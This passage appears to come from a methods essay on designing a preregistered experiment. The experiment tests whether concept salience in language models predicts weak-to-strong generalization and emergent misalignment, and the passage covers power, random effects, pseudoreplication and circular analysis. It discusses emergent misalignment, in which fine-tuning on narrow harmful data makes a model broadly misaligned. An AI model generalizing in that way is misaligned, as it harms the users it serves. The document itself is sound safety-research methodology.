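The terms $u_m$, $u'_m$, $v_d$ and $w_{md}$ are random effects, which treat the models and datasets as samples from larger populations. They also account for the correlation between results from the same model. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), which studies how accuracy in many languages changes with model size, warns that leaving out such terms makes confidence intervals too narrow. It gives each model family its own intercept and slope for size. Adding these would be sensible here if there are enough families.

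Suppose $\beta_2$ is 0.12. If $\beta_3$ is 0.02, one extra standard deviation of salience raises $G$ by 0.12 on the weak-label side and by 0.14 on the harmful side, which is what the same-rule reading predicts. If $\beta_3$ is −0.12, salience has no effect on the harmful side, and if $\beta_3$ is −0.24, one extra standard deviation lowers $G$ by 0.12 on that side.

The experimenter should decide in advance how large a difference between the slopes still counts as equal, and claim equality only if the whole 95% interval for $\beta_3$ falls within that range. A $\beta_3$ that isn't significantly different from 0 is not enough. If its interval runs from −0.14 to 0.18, for example, the slope on the harmful side could be anything from about 0 to 0.30.

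The opposite mistake is to infer a difference because one result is significant and the other isn't. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes this error as very common. With eight models, a correlation of 0.75 on weak labels would be significant and one of 0.65 on harmful answers would not, but the difference between them is less than a third of its standard error.

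The experimenter can test the same-feature reading by adding the other concept's salience to the regression, so that the salience of truth is also a predictor of misalignment and the salience of the bad character is also a predictor of PGR. If the two effects share only the rule, the coefficients on these added terms should be close to 0.

The choice of random effects can change the conclusion. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) finds that a regression of this kind can change which rankings of six models are believable, but only with the right random effects, and presents its own first attempt as a cautionary example. *DEPART* (2026), another study of many languages, omits its most detailed interaction because one observation for each combination of model, benchmark and language is too few to estimate it. With one run per combination,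 the matched experiment likewise could not separate $w_{md}$ from $\varepsilon_{mdr}$, but it has three.

### How many models are enough?

The correlation between model size and emergent misalignment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* is 0.67, from 13 models. To find the uncertainty, we convert the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal (the Fisher transformation):

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1 + r}{1 - r} = 0.81 \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n - 3}} = 0.32$$

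The 95% interval for $z$ is 0.81 ± 1.96 × 0.32, or 0.19 to 1.43. This converts to a correlation between 0.19 and 0.89, so size could account for anywhere from 4% to 80% of the variation. Raising the lower end of the correlation range to 0.5 would take about 60 models.

Even this interval is optimistic, because it assumes that the 13 models are independent. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* acknowledges that two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, or differences between model families could account for the correlation. Makin and Orban de Xivry show with simulated data that a single outlier or two separate clusters of points can produce a correlation between unrelated variables.

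Testing each model on several datasets helps less than it seems to. Six models crossed with four datasets give 24 results, and with 24 independent cases, any correlation above 0.40 would be significant. But if the salience score belongs to the model, there are only six different scores, and with six cases the correlation has to exceed 0.81. The effective number of cases lies somewhere in between. For $M$ models and $D$ datasets, it is about

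$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{MD}{1 + (D - 1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between a model's results on different datasets, after allowing for the average effect of each dataset. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 24 results are worth 9.6 independent ones. Doubling the number of datasets raises this only to 10.7, while doubling the number of models raises it to 19.2.

Treating related observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. It also affects studies of language models. Chen and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated conversations with each of several fine-tuned models, 100 for each of 15 failure modes. When they accounted for conversations about the same failure mode being similar, their error bars became about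 three times as wide, and no model was still clearly worse than the original. Their forecaster has only one predictor that differs between models for a given dataset and failure mode. That predictor was no longer significant when they accounted for results from the same dataset being related (p rose from 0.003 to 0.09).

Four training sets are a weak basis for claims about harmful data in general. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* describes a similar problem in brain imaging, where few researchers would trust a study with five highly variable people per condition, yet many use equally few pictures or words.

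If the true correlation were 0.6 on each side, an experiment with eight models would detect it on a given side only about a third of the time, and on both sides about one time in nine if the two were independent. An 80% chance of detecting it on one side would require about 20 models. The matched experiment's 144 runs would cover 24 models with one run per arm instead of three. That looks like the better use of the runs, even though each result would be noisier, as long as the experimenter repeats the runs for a few models to estimate the noise.

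### How choosing afterwards inflates a correlation

Suppose a salience score is unrelated to the outcome, but the experimenter can compute it at five layers and four steering strengths. Each of the 20 versions will correlate with the outcome a little by chance. If the versions are independent, the best one will typically have a correlation of about 0.67 across eight models, or 0.38 across 24. The real inflation is smaller because the versions overlap, but trying more latents and prompts adds more versions.

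Researchers have similar freedom in how they measure the outcome. The first study of emergent misalignment reported a rate of 20% on eight questions that its researchers had picked after seeing the answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that the rate on the first study's 48 pre-registered questions was 6%. When the same paper measures misalignment by the share of bad completions instead of the average score, the correlation between misalignment and model size rises from 0.67 to 0.76.

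The best layer differs between models, which is a legitimate reason to adapt the measurement to each one. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain recordings, where the timing of a response varies between experiments. *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses* (Bowman, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) describes what it considers an important source of results that don't replicate, the common practice of placing the analysis window around peaks in the data already collected.

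The experimenter can keep the flexibility by committing to a rule for choosing the layer instead of to a specific layer. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests that a preregistration could specify the method for choosing a setting, and here that method could be picking the layer on a validation set. This uses the same models twice, but *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that reusing data doesn't always invalidate a test. The validation set also contains no outcomes.

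### What to register in advance

Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, propose registering a forecasting study in two stages. Researchers define the problem before fitting anything, then record the finished model before testing it. Adapted to the matched experiment, the first registration would fix:

- the prompts and answers for building each probe and vector, and the rules for choosing layers, latents and steering strengths
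- the test questions, the judge, the stopping point, and whether $G$ uses percentages or log odds
- the controls, the random effects, and what to simplify if the regression can't estimate them all
- the predicted sign of every relationship, and the largest difference between slopes that counts as equal
- the held-out models and datasets, and the rule for models whose gap is too small

The experimenter would then fit the formula on the first group of models. The second registration would contain the finished formula, any changes to the plan, and a numerical forecast for every held-out case.

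Hofman and colleagues show how much the definition of success can matter. On one dataset of social media posts, a model can predict whether a post will get at least ten reposts with nearly 100% accuracy, mostly because few posts do. Predicting the number of reposts gives an $R^2$ of only about 35%. A forecast of whether any misalignment appears could similarly look impressive if one outcome is much more common than the other.

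They also watched six PhD students use their template. When asked what they would do if the test result was disappointing, three students described steps that would have meant going back to the test data. The matched experiment can prevent this if the experimenter publishes the forecasts before anyone starts fine-tuning the held-out models, because the test results don't exist until those models are fine-tuned.

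### What each outcome would mean

| Outcome | What survives | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| One measurement forecasts both results, beyond the controls | The same-feature reading, if the signs are as registered | Whether the placebo does as well, and whether changing the feature changes both results |
| Truth probes forecast PGR, and persona latents forecast misalignment | The same-rule reading, if one formula fits both sides. If not, salience matters on each side but in different ways | Whether the formula transfers once both sides use the same kind of measurement |
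| The relation disappears once size is controlled | Neither reading gains support | Models of the same size, and checkpoints of one model |
| The relation changes sign between sides | Not the same-rule reading. A same-feature reading survives only if it predicted the reversal | Whether the reversal appears in new models |
| Salience forecasts only one of the results | A salience account of that result alone | Whether the other side had enough models and enough variation in its outcome |

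The row on model size doesn't refute the salience hypothesis. Larger models may gain more because truth is more salient in them, in which case controlling for size would remove a real effect of salience.

The meaning of a change of sign also depends on which reading is being tested. The same-rule reading measures the salience of the matching concept for each phenomenon and predicts that more salience means more generalization in both, so a clear reversal would refute it. The same-feature reading uses a single truth measurement for both phenomena and could fit either result, because salient truth might protect a model from misalignment or, if truth and malice are two ends of one axis, make it more prone to it. The preregistration has to name one reading, because a researcher who chose after seeing the results could fit either sign.

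### Can a flexible notion of salience fit anything?

The main objection to this approach is that a defender of the hypothesis can choose a version of it after seeing the results. If truth probes don't predict PGR, they can say that steering measures salience better. If steering fails too, they can try other layers, prompts and vectors.

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy* proposes a measure called significance, which is how much a concept changes the model's predictions on pre-training text for a weight change of a given size. The general solution scores higher on it than the narrow one. But the paper acknowledges that the idea is still ill defined and that none of its measures has been validated for prediction.

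If the experimenter publishes a layer rule, a formula and a set of forecasts beforehand, they can't adjust that measurement to fit the results, and the forecasts can be wrong. This is a good answer as far as the forecaster is concerned.

A failed forecast wouldn't settle whether the salience hypothesis is wrong, because it could mean that salience doesn't matter or that the chosen score measured it badly. Defenders of the hypothesis can propose a better score, but they should test it on new models and keep reporting the earlier failures. They should also say which results would make them abandon the hypothesis. A reasonable rule might be to abandon it if probes, projections and steering all fail to predict outcomes across 20 or more models, and rescaling a concept changes those scores but not the outcomes. At that point, no one would have found a way to predict outcomes from salience. People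 could still use the word to describe what a model has learned, but not to explain why the model learned it.
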